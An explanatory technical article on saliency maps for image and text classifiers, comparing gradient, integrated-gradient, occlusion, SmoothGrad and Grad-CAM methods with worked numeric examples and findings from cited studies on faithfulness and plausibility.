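# Saliency maps for convolutional, recurrent and transformer models in image classification and sentiment analysis

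## What does a saliency map measure?

A saliency map assigns a number to each part of a machine-learning model's input, intended to show how much that part mattered to one of the model's outputs. The parts are pixels in a photograph, words or pieces of words in a sentence, and time steps in a sensor recording. Software usually displays the numbers as colours over the input. A map for the class "dog" might be brightest around the dog's face, and a map for a film review labelled "negative" might shade the word "dull". Developers use saliency maps to check whether a classifier relies on an object or on its background, and to look for faults in a model or its training data.

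Saliency maps took their present form in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, in which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed them for a network that sorted photographs into 1,000 classes. They credited work from 2010 with a similar idea for a different kind of classifier. Textbooks such as *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still use their definition, in which a saliency map is the gradient of the predicted class score with respect to every input pixel. Since 2013, researchers have proposed many other ways to compute the maps, and these do not all measure the same thing.

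### The class score and its gradient

A classifier is a function. It takes an input x, which is a long list of numbers, and returns one number S_c(x) for each class c. These numbers are the class scores, or logits, and the class with the highest score is the model's answer. A sentiment classifier may have two classes, positive and negative, or five, from very negative to very positive. A last step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

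P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k)

Most saliency maps explain a class's score rather than its probability. A probability can rise just because the scores of other classes fall, which is why Simonyan and colleagues used scores when they generated images to represent a class. Maps of the probability can also be very faint when the model is most confident. The derivative of P_c with respect to an input is P_c × (S_c′ − Σ_k P_k S_k′), where the prime marks the derivative of a score. When P_c is close to 1, the sum is close to S_c′, so the bracket shrinks towards zero for every part of the input. Practice varies, however. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines its method for an output between 0 and 1, while the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) takes the logit as the quantity to explain. From here on, S(x) stands for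 the score of one chosen class.

The gradient of S is the list of its partial derivatives, ∂S/∂xᵢ, one for each input number. Each is the rate at which the score changes when xᵢ changes slightly and everything else stays fixed. If the derivative is 3, adding 0.01 to xᵢ raises the score by about 0.03. Backpropagation computes all of these derivatives in a single backward pass, working layer by layer from the output to the input. Training uses the same procedure to determine how to adjust the model's weights. A saliency map keeps the weights fixed and uses the derivatives with respect to the input.

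What the input numbers are depends on the kind of network.

A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across an image. At each position, a filter multiplies the pixels beneath it by its weights and adds up the products. These sums form a new grid called a feature map. The network then replaces negative values with zero, using the function ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), and often keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood (max pooling). In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) studied a typical network of the time. Its first layer applied 96 filters of 7 by 7 pixels to a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, later layers applied filters to the resulting feature maps, and the final layers turned the remaining 9,216 numbers into class scores. Here x is the list of pixel values, three per pixel for red, green and blue.

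A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time. For text, a lookup table first gives each word its embedding, a vector of perhaps a few hundred numbers. At each word, the network computes a new vector, called the hidden state, from the previous hidden state and the word's embedding. In a simple sentiment classifier, the class score is a weighted sum of the entries of the last hidden state, so the first word's effect on the score must pass through every later update. The LSTM, long the standard recurrent design, adds gates, which are multipliers between 0 and 1 that control how much passes from one step to the next. The input x is now the whole sequence of embeddings.

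A transformer processes all its tokens at once. A token is a word or piece of a word in text, and a square patch in an image. Each token becomes a vector that also encodes its position. In every layer, each token's vector receives a weighted sum of the others' vectors, and the weights are called attention weights. Many transformer classifiers compute the class score from the last layer's vector for an extra token, called the class token. Because the layers mix the vectors, the vector at a word's position soon holds information from other words. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, give this as a reason not to treat an attention weight as the importance of the word at that position. The derivative of the class score with respect to a token's embedding, by contrast, accounts for every path from that embedding to the score.

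All three model types are chains of differentiable steps, so the same formulas apply to each. The exception is ReLU at zero, where it has no derivative and software assigns the derivative a value.

### Sensitivity and contribution

Simonyan and colleagues started from a linear model, S(x) = w·x + b, in which the size of each weight shows how strongly the score depends on that pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but close to one particular image x₀ a linear function approximates it:

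S(x) ≈ S(x₀) + Σᵢ (∂S/∂xᵢ) × (xᵢ − x₀ᵢ)

The derivatives at x₀ play the part of the weights. Their magnitudes form the map known as the plain gradient:

plain gradient: |∂S/∂xᵢ|

A large value marks a pixel where a small change would alter the score a great deal. This is sensitivity. It differs from contribution, which is the amount that the present value of the pixel adds to the score. The simplest measure of contribution keeps the sign of the derivative and multiplies it by the input's own value:

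gradient times input: xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ

A map of sensitivity and a map of contribution can both be correct and still rank the same inputs differently. Suppose a model's score is 3a + 0.5b, with a = 0.1 and b = 4. The gradients are 3 for a and 0.5 for b, so a map of sensitivity ranks a first, by a factor of six. But a contributes only 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 to the total score of 2.3, while b contributes 0.5 × 4 = 2.0, so a map of contribution ranks b first.

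Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, make the same point with an example of two investments, x₁ and x₂, which grow to a total of 1.05x₁ + 10x₂ in ten years. An investor with a spare dollar should put it into x₂. But if the investor starts with 100,000 dollars in x₁ and 1,000 in x₂, x₁ accounts for 105,000 of the final 115,000 dollars and x₂ for only 10,000.

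Unlike sensitivity, contribution is always measured relative to a reference input, called the baseline, which stands for "no information". The contributions of 0.3 for a and 2.0 for b are relative to zero. If b is usually 3.8 and we compare it with that value instead, it contributes only 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and a again ranks first. Gradient times input always uses a baseline of zero, whether or not zero is meaningful for the data.

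Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, point out that if black has the value 0, gradient times input can never highlight a black ball on a white background, however much the classifier depends on the ball. Many networks, including the one that Zeiler and Fergus studied, first subtract the average image from the input, so the pixels that match the average image must score zero instead. Multiplying by the input also makes maps look crisper, but Smilkov and colleagues warn that some of the crispness may come from the picture itself, because a sharp edge in the photograph produces an edge in the map even if the gradient has none.

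Anyone making a saliency map must also decide whether to keep the sign of each derivative or take its absolute value. Ancona and colleagues left the plain gradient out of their comparison because taking its absolute value hides evidence against the class. Smilkov and colleagues found that whether the sign is useful depends on the data. In a set of white handwritten digits on black, a positive derivative means that a whiter pixel would favour the class. In ordinary photographs, a white ball on a dark background and a dark ball on a bright background give derivatives of opposite sign for the same object, and absolute values produced clearer maps.

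Researchers name these maps inconsistently, so the formula is a safer guide than the name to what a map measures. Simonyan and colleagues call the plain gradient a saliency map. Bastings and Filippova say that the gradient measures sensitivity, and they reserve "saliency" for gradient times input and related methods. Smilkov and colleagues call all of them sensitivity maps.

Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, tested whether different methods converge on one explanation of a nonlinear network, in a case where they could calculate the right answers. They trained a small network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that describe a simplified, chaotic form of convection, a short time ahead. The network's forecasts were very accurate (R² of 0.9999 on held-out data). Since the equations are known, the researchers could derive from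 them, without the network, both how sensitive the future state is to each variable and how much each variable contributes. They found that the families of methods measured different things, rather than approximating a single explanation more or less well. The network's sensitivities and contributions could also differ most from the physical ones where its forecasts were best. The system has only three variables, far fewer than the inputs in a photograph or a review, but very few experiments have such a reliable reference.

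### Saturation, noise and the choice of slope

Gradient times input measures contribution correctly for a linear model, because the slope is the same everywhere. In a network the slope at the actual input can be unrepresentative. Sundararajan and colleagues give a minimal example:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

This function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 its value is 1, all of it due to x, since the value at x = 0 is 0. Yet the gradient at x = 2 is 0, and so is gradient times input, because the function has saturated, meaning that small changes in x no longer affect its value. A classifier may behave like this when an image contains far more evidence for a class than the classifier needs. The plain gradient correctly measures the sensitivity as zero, but is useless here for measuring how much x contributed to the output.

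Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, averages the slope along a straight path from a baseline x′ to the input x, and multiplies the average by the distance travelled:

integrated gradients: (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

For f, with baseline 0 and input 2, the path runs from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the average slope is 0.5 and the contribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals f(2) − f(0). The contributions from integrated gradients always add up to the difference between the output at the input and at the baseline, a property called completeness. In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over points on the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were enough to come within 5% in most of their models, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They advise developers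 to check the total and add points if it is too far from the expected difference.

Occlusion does without derivatives. It removes a part of the input and records how far the score falls:

occlusion: S(x) − S(x with part i removed)

Zeiler and Fergus did this by moving a grey square across a photograph and recording the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and with the face hidden and the ball visible the network's answer became "tennis ball". Occlusion is easy to explain, and on f it gives the right answer of 1. But it is slow, because every part requires a new run of the model, and the result depends on how much of the input is hidden at once. Ancona and colleagues found that on their example image only the larger patches produced a map centred on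 the main subject. *Grad-CAM* (2016), which introduced a coarser kind of heatmap for convolutional networks, compares six square sizes from 10 by 10 to 90 by 90 pixels and uses 35 by 35, chosen by eye as a compromise between sharp and smooth.

In text, the natural part to remove is a word. In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) set the word's embedding to zero and measured the fall in either the class score or the probability. Other researchers delete the word. Either way, the altered input may be unlike anything in the training data, so part of the fall may occur because the input is unusual, not because the word is missing. Bastings and Filippova note this weakness for occlusion in general.

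Ancona and colleagues show that, with a baseline of zero, occlusion can be written as the input's value times a slope, just like gradient times input and integrated gradients. Gradient times input uses the slope at the input itself. Integrated gradients uses the average slope as all the inputs move together from the baseline to their actual values. Occlusion of a single feature uses the average slope as that feature alone moves from zero to its actual value and the rest stay at theirs.

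Saturation is not the only trouble with a slope at a single point. Maps of the plain gradient tend to look like static, with bright pixels scattered over the whole image. Smilkov and colleagues took one photograph, moved a tiny distance away from it in a random direction, and plotted the derivatives for one pixel along the way. The start and end images look identical to a person, and the network classified every image on the path correctly, but the derivatives swung widely. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the image many times and averages the resulting gradients:

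SmoothGrad: (1/n) Σₖ ∂S/∂xᵢ (x + εₖ), with each εₖ drawn from N(0, σ²)

Noise of 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well on the network tested, and averaging more than about 50 samples hardly changed the map. If the gradients keep their signs, their average estimates the gradient of a blurred score function, in which the average of S over the neighbourhood of x replaces S(x). SmoothGrad therefore still measures sensitivity, but to larger changes in the input. The SmoothGrad paper judged the improvement by visual inspection of 200 images and acknowledges that the static it removed might have been a true description of the network, so a cleaner map is not necessarily more accurate.

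The table shows the five methods applied to three small functions. The baseline is zero, and the noise for SmoothGrad has a standard deviation of 0.3. The values keep their signs.

| Method | 3a + 0.5b at a = 0.1, b = 4 | 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2 | min(x₁, x₂) at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 3 and 0.5 | 0 | 1 and 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 and 0.5 | about 0 | about 1 and 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0.3 and 2.0 | 0 | 1 and 0 |
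| Integrated gradients | 0.3 and 2.0 | 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Occlusion | 0.3 and 2.0 | 1 | 1 and 1 |

In the last column, the output is the smaller of two numbers, so setting either to zero lowers it from 1 to 0. Occlusion therefore credits each with 1, for a total of 2, even though the output is 1. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the path. A method from the economics of cost sharing would give each a half. Sundararajan and colleagues, who discuss this function, concede that preferring one division over another is somewhat subjective.

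Ancona and colleagues proved that the difficulty is general. Unless a model behaves linearly, none of the methods they studied, including integrated gradients and occlusion, can produce scores that add up to the change in output when a group of features is removed, for groups of every size. A single score per feature cannot capture how features interact. The problem disappeared in a shallow network for film reviews, where each word contributed almost independently of its context and all the methods agreed. On Inception V3, a deeper image network, the gradient-based methods were poor at identifying even the sign of a feature's effect. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and they ask researchers to report the baseline, the path and the output explained for every published map. This seems right, because two maps with different baselines can disagree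 even when both are correct.

### From many derivatives to one score

The formulas so far give one score for each input number, but a colour pixel consists of three numbers and a word is represented by several hundred. Researchers have to combine these scores to get one per pixel or word, and they do not always report how they did so when they publish a map.

Simonyan and colleagues set a pixel's saliency to the largest absolute derivative among its red, green and blue values. A word's saliency is commonly computed in one of two ways. The first is the norm of the gradient, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which measures how sensitive the model's score is to moving the embedding in the most effective direction. Arras and colleagues use the squared norm, which leaves the ranking of words unchanged. The second is gradient times input, which multiplies each derivative by the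 corresponding entry of the embedding and sums the products. Some implementations average the signed products instead, which only divides every word's saliency by the same number.

Take a word with the embedding (1, 1) and the gradient (0.6, −0.6). The norm of the gradient is √(0.36 + 0.36), or 0.85. The products of the embedding and gradient entries are 0.6 and −0.6, which sum to 0. The word could therefore be the most important in the sentence by the norm but irrelevant by the sum. The norm is large because the score would change quickly if the first entry of the embedding rose and the second fell. The sum is zero because the embedding is perpendicular to the gradient, so making it slightly longer or shorter has no effect on the score. This is the same distinction between sensitivity and contribution, applied to a single word. The mean of the products is also 0, but the mean of their absolute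 values is 0.6, so "mean" alone does not describe a method. Finding out how often such choices change the ranking of words in a trained model requires measurement.

The colour channels of an image are also fixed as red, green and blue, whereas the axes of an embedding are arbitrary. If all the axes were rotated and the next layer adjusted to compensate, the model would behave identically. Such a rotation does not change the norm of the derivatives or the sum of their products with the embedding's entries, but it can change the sum, mean or largest entry of the derivatives alone. Simonyan and colleagues used the largest entry across the colour channels, so their rule is a poor choice for words.

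A derivative describes the effect of a very small change in the input, which is possible for a picture but not for a word. Raising the brightness of one pixel from 120 to 121 on the usual scale of 0 to 255 gives another picture that a camera might have taken. A vocabulary is a finite set of points in the embedding space, so moving the embedding of "good" slightly in any direction gives a point that matches no word. The derivative still correctly describes the function S, but for inputs that no sentence can produce. Multiplying the gradient by the difference between the embeddings of "good" and "bad" gives an estimate of the effect of swapping them. But the swap is a large change, and when S is curved, the gradient at "good" may be a poor guide to the value of S at "bad".

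The same gap affects baselines. Sundararajan and colleagues observe that a black image is a valid input for an image classifier, whereas an embedding of all zeros corresponds to no text. They use the zero embedding anyway, arguing that training tends to leave unimportant words with short vectors. The gap also complicates a common test of explanations, which is to alter the input imperceptibly and see whether the map stays the same. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) notes that such tests are difficult to apply to language because its inputs are discrete.

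### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish faithful explanations, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output, from plausible ones, which convince a human reader. A map that highlights "dull" and "tedious" in a negative review is plausible because a person would underline the same words, but it is not faithful if the classifier actually relied on the director's name. A plausible but unfaithful map is especially unhelpful to a developer looking for faults, because it hides them.

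When people judge a saliency map by eye, it is hard to ignore how plausible it looks. Ancona and colleagues show two maps for a handwritten zero, both from the same convolutional network. The integrated gradients map highlights the empty middle of the digit, which looks sensible because the hole is what makes it a zero. The occlusion map is more scattered. The researchers then blanked out pixels one by one in the order given by each map. For roughly the first 20 pixels, the occlusion order changed the output faster, even though its map looks less plausible. After that, the integrated gradients order changed it faster. They attribute this to occlusion capturing the effect of each pixel alone, while integrated gradients captures the effect of many pixels together.

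Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement therefore has no place in a test of faithfulness. People who need an explanation do not know how the model works, so they cannot tell whether the explanation matches its workings. An explanation can also help people do their job without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

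*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes how current work on language models estimates plausibility by checking how closely the highlighted words match those marked by human annotators. Faithfulness must also be estimated, because nobody can observe the model's reasoning directly. The usual tests remove the highlighted words and measure how far the model's confidence falls, or keep only those words and check whether the prediction stays the same. Plausibility and faithfulness can conflict. When Sun compared three forms of highlighting, pairs of related phrases did best on most measures but showed a trade-off between the removal test and agreement with human annotators.

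Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no method will ever be perfectly faithful, because an explanation simplifies the model and so must lose some information. They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree that may vary with the model, the task and the individual input. For example, a method might be faithful enough for sentiment analysis of film reviews but not for question answering.

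## What does a map show in a convolutional network, for an image and for a sentence?

Convolutional networks classify both photographs and sentences, so we can compare their saliency maps across the two tasks while keeping the architecture the same. The filters slide over pixels in two dimensions in an image network and over words in one dimension in a sentence network. The formula for the plain gradient is the same for both, but almost every pixel in a photograph gets a nonzero score, while many words in a sentence can get exactly zero. Most of this difference comes from pooling, which condenses the feature maps before the final classifier.

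### Finding an object with the plain gradient

Simonyan and colleagues used a network with five convolutional layers followed by fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. They trained it on the 1.2 million labelled photographs of the 2013 ImageNet competition. For each photograph, they computed the plain gradient for the highest-scoring class on ten cropped and mirrored versions and averaged the ten maps.

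The backward pass follows a fixed rule for each kind of layer:

- A convolution sends the gradient back through the same filter, flipped.
- A ReLU passes the gradient on if its input was positive and otherwise blocks it.
- Max-pooling passes the whole gradient to the position that held the maximum and gives zero to the rest.

The labels named the object in each photograph but did not give its position. Simonyan and colleagues tested whether the maps could be used to find it. They expected a map to cover only the most distinctive part of an object, so they used it as the starting point for a segmentation by colour. They took pixels in the top 5% of the map as samples of the object's colours and pixels in the bottom 30% as samples of the background. The GraphCut algorithm then divided the whole picture into object and background. They used the largest connected piece of object as the outline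 and a box around it as the estimated position.

They repeated this for the five highest-scoring classes and entered the boxes in the competition, where the error rate was 46.4%. The winning entry, which was trained on hand-drawn boxes, had an error rate of 29.9%. The group's entry from the year before, also trained on such boxes, had an error rate of 50.0%. The 46.4% is a good result for a by-product of classification, although the colour segmentation contributed to it.

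The result shows that large gradients fall on or near the object often enough to start a segmentation, but it is weaker evidence that the maps are faithful. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, reject location as a test of faithfulness. If a classifier recognises trains by the tracks, a faithful map highlights the tracks, which a localisation test counts as an error.

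### Why raw image maps look noisy

ReLU and max-pooling act as switches. For a given image, each ReLU is on or off, and each pooling window selects the position with the maximum value. As long as no switch changes, the network is linear and its gradient is constant. When a small change to the image flips a switch, the score changes only slightly but the gradient jumps.

Suppose a score is 3 × max(p, q), where p and q are neighbouring pixels with values 0.50 and 0.49. The score is 1.50, and the gradient is 3 for p and 0 for q. If q increases by 0.02, the score becomes 1.53, and the gradient becomes 0 for p and 3 for q. Nobody could tell the two images apart, but the bright spot in the map has moved from p to q. A deep network contains many operations that switch between inputs like this, and a faint change in the image can switch a large number of them.

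Depth makes this worse. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017) found that the gradients of a plain ReLU network increasingly resemble white noise as layers are added. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, greatly reduce the effect. In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) proposed that noise also arises because irrelevant features pass through ReLUs, which lets the gradient flow back to them. Their remedy applies a threshold at each layer of the backward pass.

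Pooling also adds a regular pattern to the map. When a max-pooling layer reduces each block of 2 by 2 values to one, the backward pass gives the full gradient to one position in the block and none to the other three. Average pooling gives each position a quarter. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) found a checkerboard in the gradients of ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, and the amount of fine detail jumped at each max-pooling layer. An untrained copy of the network behaved similarly, so training cannot be the source of the pattern. Replacing max pooling with average pooling made the fine detail much weaker.

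Muzellec and colleagues then filtered the finest detail out of the gradient. The filtered gradient predicted the effect of small changes to the input almost as well as the original, which suggests that the filter removed little useful information. Their method, FORGrad, applies such a filter to existing saliency maps, and it improved the maps' scores on tests that delete or insert pixels. However, they chose the filter strength that scored best on those same tests with training images, so some improvement was to be expected.

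Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) conclude in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* that the grain reflects real behaviour of the network, because the score of a ReLU network does depend on fine detail and sometimes on single pixels. They trained networks that differed only in how sharply the ReLU bends at zero. On a small set of ImageNet photographs, rounding off the bend roughly halved their measure of fine detail in the plain gradient, from 0.390 to 0.202.

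I think both groups are right. The static correctly shows how the score responds to tiny changes, even where it comes from the layout of the layers rather than the training data. It matters to someone studying imperceptible attacks on a classifier, but is mostly a nuisance to someone asking which object the classifier relied on.

How an image classifier is trained also affects its saliency maps. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) reports that ordinary training still gives noisy, diffuse maps. Training on images altered to fool the network gave sharper maps, but these were sometimes brittle. Smoothing the network's feature maps during this training made the saliency maps sparse and coherent.

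### Grad-CAM and the pooling it assumes

Grad-CAM avoids most of the static by stopping the backward pass at the last convolutional layer. The feature maps there are small grids, and each cell responds to a pattern in a large region of the image. Call the k-th feature map Aᵏ, and let Z be its number of cells. The first step is to compute the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell and average it over each map:

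αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

The average αₖ is the weight of that feature map for the class. The second step adds up the weighted maps and replaces negative totals with zero:

Grad-CAM: ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ)

The last step enlarges the small grid to the size of the photograph by interpolation.

For example, two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells could have average gradients of 1 for the first and −0.5 for the second.

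| Cell | Map 1 | Map 2 | Weighted sum | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Top right | 0 | 3 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bottom right | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The enlarged heatmap is brightest at the top left and blank at the top right, where the second map responds strongly to something that counts against the class.

The averaging comes from an older method, class activation mapping or CAM, which *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) introduced for one type of network. In such a network, global average pooling reduces each feature map to its mean, and the class score is a weighted sum of the means. Leaving out a constant, and writing wₖ for the classifier's weights:

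S = Σₖ wₖ × (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aᵏᵢⱼ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ (Σₖ wₖ Aᵏᵢⱼ)

The second form is the same sum in a different order, with the class score written as the average of a grid of local class scores, which is the CAM map. The derivative of S with respect to any cell of map k is wₖ/Z, the same for every cell, so averaging the gradients loses no information. In the example, weights of 4 and −2 would give the gradients of 1 and −0.5. Both feature maps have a mean of 1, so the class score is 4 − 2 = 2, and the four weighted sums in the table also add up to 2.

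The assumption holds for many networks. Draelos and Carin list ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet as having this design, and *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) notes that it is widely used in modern image classifiers. In these networks, Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer exactly divides the class score among image locations, before the final ReLU.

That ReLU removes the evidence against the class, so the cells in the example add up to 3.5 instead of 2. *Grad-CAM* justifies the step by reporting that object localisation error rose from 59.65% to 74.98% without it. The negative cells are still useful to a developer who wants to know why a score is low.

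Older networks such as VGG-16 feed the last feature maps into fully connected layers, which can weight each cell differently. Suppose the gradients for map 1 are 0 at the top left, 1 at the top right, 0 at the bottom left and 3 at the bottom right. Their average is still 1, so the Grad-CAM map does not change and the top left is still the brightest cell. But that cell contributed nothing, because map 1's gradient and map 2's value are both 0 there. The only positive contribution was 3 × 1 = 3, from the bottom right.

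HiResCAM, the alternative that Draelos and Carin propose, skips the averaging:

HiResCAM: Σₖ (∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ) × Aᵏᵢⱼ

This is gradient times input, applied to the feature maps instead of the pixels. If a single fully connected layer follows the last convolution, the products are the terms the network adds to get the class score, so the map is exact. With several fully connected layers, neither method is guaranteed to give an exact map.

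Draelos and Carin compared Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on photographs of 20 kinds of object, using networks for which HiResCAM is exact. Grad-CAM's maps differed from the true contributions for every kind of object. Yet crowd workers who saw both maps side by side judged Grad-CAM's highlights bigger, rounder and more focused on the named object for most classes. Grad-CAM's maps also overlapped slightly better with the objects' outlines (31.8% against 29.1% in one of the two networks). Grad-CAM's maps were therefore more plausible, even though they were less faithful to the model. In chest scans this error could mislead a doctor, because Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and body wall for two lung findings that the model had based on the lungs.

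Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a network that could not use part of its input. In a variant of VGG-16, they fixed at zero all the weights connecting the classifier to the bottom nine of the 14 rows in the last feature maps, so the lowest 54 of the 224 rows of pixels had no influence on the output. The network still reached 87.0% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet. They then gave it pictures with one object in the usable part and another of the same class in the unusable part. Grad-CAM and most of its variants assigned positive scores to the second object. The cause is again that these methods give each feature map a single weight, so they highlight every place where the map's pattern occurs, whether or not the classifier uses that place.

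### What a coarse grid leaves out

For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a ResNet's last feature maps have 7 by 7 cells, so each cell stands for a square of 32 by 32 pixels. A saliency map made from these cells cannot separate two details inside one square. Interpolation turns the 49 numbers into a smooth image but adds no information. Even with the 14 by 14 grids of VGG-16, *Grad-CAM* reports that thin bicycles went unmarked in a segmentation experiment.

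The edges of a highlight also don't precisely mark which pixels mattered, because a cell's value depends on a region much larger than the square it covers. In the masked network of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, the nine disconnected rows cover about 144 rows of pixels in the enlarged map. Only 54 of those pixel rows had no influence on the score, while the other 90 still affected it through cells higher up.

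Applying Grad-CAM to an earlier layer gives a finer grid, but its developers found that localisation became steadily worse, because earlier layers respond to edges and textures that many classes share. They also tried multiplying the Grad-CAM map by a finer map from guided backpropagation, which blocks negative gradients during the backward pass. People shown a combined map for one of two objects in a photograph identified that object 61.23% of the time, compared with 44.44% for guided backpropagation alone. However, the added detail is doubtful evidence, because guided backpropagation produces convincing pictures even for a network with random weights.

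Resolution remains a problem in current work. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review of later methods, describes much of their development as an attempt to fix Grad-CAM's coarseness and its reliance on an average gradient, which can miss local evidence or fade when the model is saturated. *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026) still identifies small and low-contrast features as the ones the averaging misses. Mehrpanah and colleagues measured how far each method's level of fine detail differs from that of the plain gradient. On ResNet-50, the gap was 0.130 for Grad-CAM and 0.017 for SmoothGrad. The plain gradient has a gap of zero by definition, so the gap measures lost detail and doesn't show whether Grad-CAM highlights the wrong place.

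The brightness of a map also does not indicate how strong the evidence is, because software usually rescales each map to run from 0 to 1. *Grad-CAM* includes a photograph of a dog and a cat, altered imperceptibly so that VGG-16 classified it as an airliner with a probability above 0.9999. The network gave "boxer", the dog's correct breed, a probability of about 10⁻²⁰, yet the map for "boxer" still highlighted the dog. *Grad-CAM* presents this as robustness, but it also means that a map can look convincing for a class to which the network assigns almost no probability.

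A coarse map is enough when the question is about a large region. The same developers trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using pictures from a search engine, but it was only 82% accurate on new pictures. The maps highlighted faces and hair, and the developers inferred from this that the network was using gender. They confirmed it by checking the training pictures, in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women, and by retraining the network. After they added female doctors and male nurses, accuracy rose to 90%.

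### A sentence network and its maximum

*Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification* (2014) describes a simple and widely used design for text. The network places the embeddings of a sentence's words in a row, and each filter slides over windows of h neighbouring words. For the window that starts at word i, the filter computes one number:

cᵢ = f(w · xᵢ:ᵢ₊ₕ₋₁ + b)

Here w holds the filter's weights, b is a constant, f is a function such as ReLU, and xᵢ:ᵢ₊ₕ₋₁ holds the joined embeddings of the h words. Max-pooling over time then keeps only the filter's largest output, wherever in the sentence it occurred. Each filter contributes one number, however long the sentence is, and the class score is a weighted sum of these numbers.

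A filter that covers two words has three windows in the sentence "a truly dull plot", namely "a truly", "truly dull" and "dull plot". If their activations are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4, the maximum is 0.9, so the backward pass sends the gradient only to "truly dull". The words "a" and "plot" get exactly zero. The word "dull" gets a score for its part in "truly dull", but none for its part in "dull plot".

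To compare how much the two words in the window selected by pooling contribute to the score, suppose each word has an embedding of two numbers. The filter's weights are (1, 0) for the first word of a window and (0, 0.5) for the second, with no added constant, and the score for "negative" equals the pooled value.

| Word | Embedding | Gradient | Norm of gradient | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
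| a | (0.1, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| truly | (0.2, 0.2) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.2 |
| dull | (0.3, 1.4) | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| plot | (0, 0.2) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The plain gradient ranks "truly" first, although "dull" contributes 0.7 of the 0.9 score. The gradient at a word consists only of the filter's weights for that position in the window. The word's embedding helps determine which window scores highest, but otherwise doesn't affect the gradient. Any other word in place of "truly" would get the same gradient norm, as long as its window still scored highest. Gradient times input is therefore the better guide to individual words for this kind of network.

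The same thing probably happened in an experiment with real reviews. Hechtlinger (2016), in *Interpretation of Prediction Models Using the Input Gradient*, trained a network with 250 three-word filters on IMDB film reviews and ranked words by the norm of their gradients. Many of the top phrases made sense, such as "painfully dull after". But in "ape was outstanding", "ape" had the largest gradient. Hechtlinger attributes this to the words that follow "ape", and the filter's arithmetic explains how they could have had this effect.

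The map's sparsity depends on the size of the network. Ten filters that each span three words can cover at most 30 words of a review. Hechtlinger's 250 filters could in principle cover 750 positions, more than the 400 words to which the reviews were cut.

A score of zero also doesn't mean a word is irrelevant. Suppose the review contains a second phrase, "utterly dull", with an activation of 0.85. It gets no gradient because max pooling selects the higher activation of "truly dull". Deleting "truly dull" would lower the pooled value by only 0.05, because max pooling would then select "utterly dull". So the gradient gives all the credit to one of two nearly interchangeable phrases, while occlusion gives very little to either.

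### Finding the telling sentences in a review

Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014), in *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents*, applied Simonyan and colleagues' method to film reviews. The lower level of their network turned the words of each sentence into an embedding, and the upper level turned these sentence embeddings into an embedding for the review. Because each sentence had its own embedding, they could use the gradient to score whole sentences as well as words.

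Denil and colleagues' network used k-max pooling, which keeps the k largest values from each filter in their original order. With k = 2, the values 3, 1, 5, 2 become 3, 5. Kalchbrenner, Grefenstette and Blunsom had used this method in a network for single sentences in *A Convolutional Neural Network for Modelling Sentences* (2014). Denil and colleagues kept the top four values within a sentence and the top two across a review, so the gradient could reach more phrases than with a single maximum.

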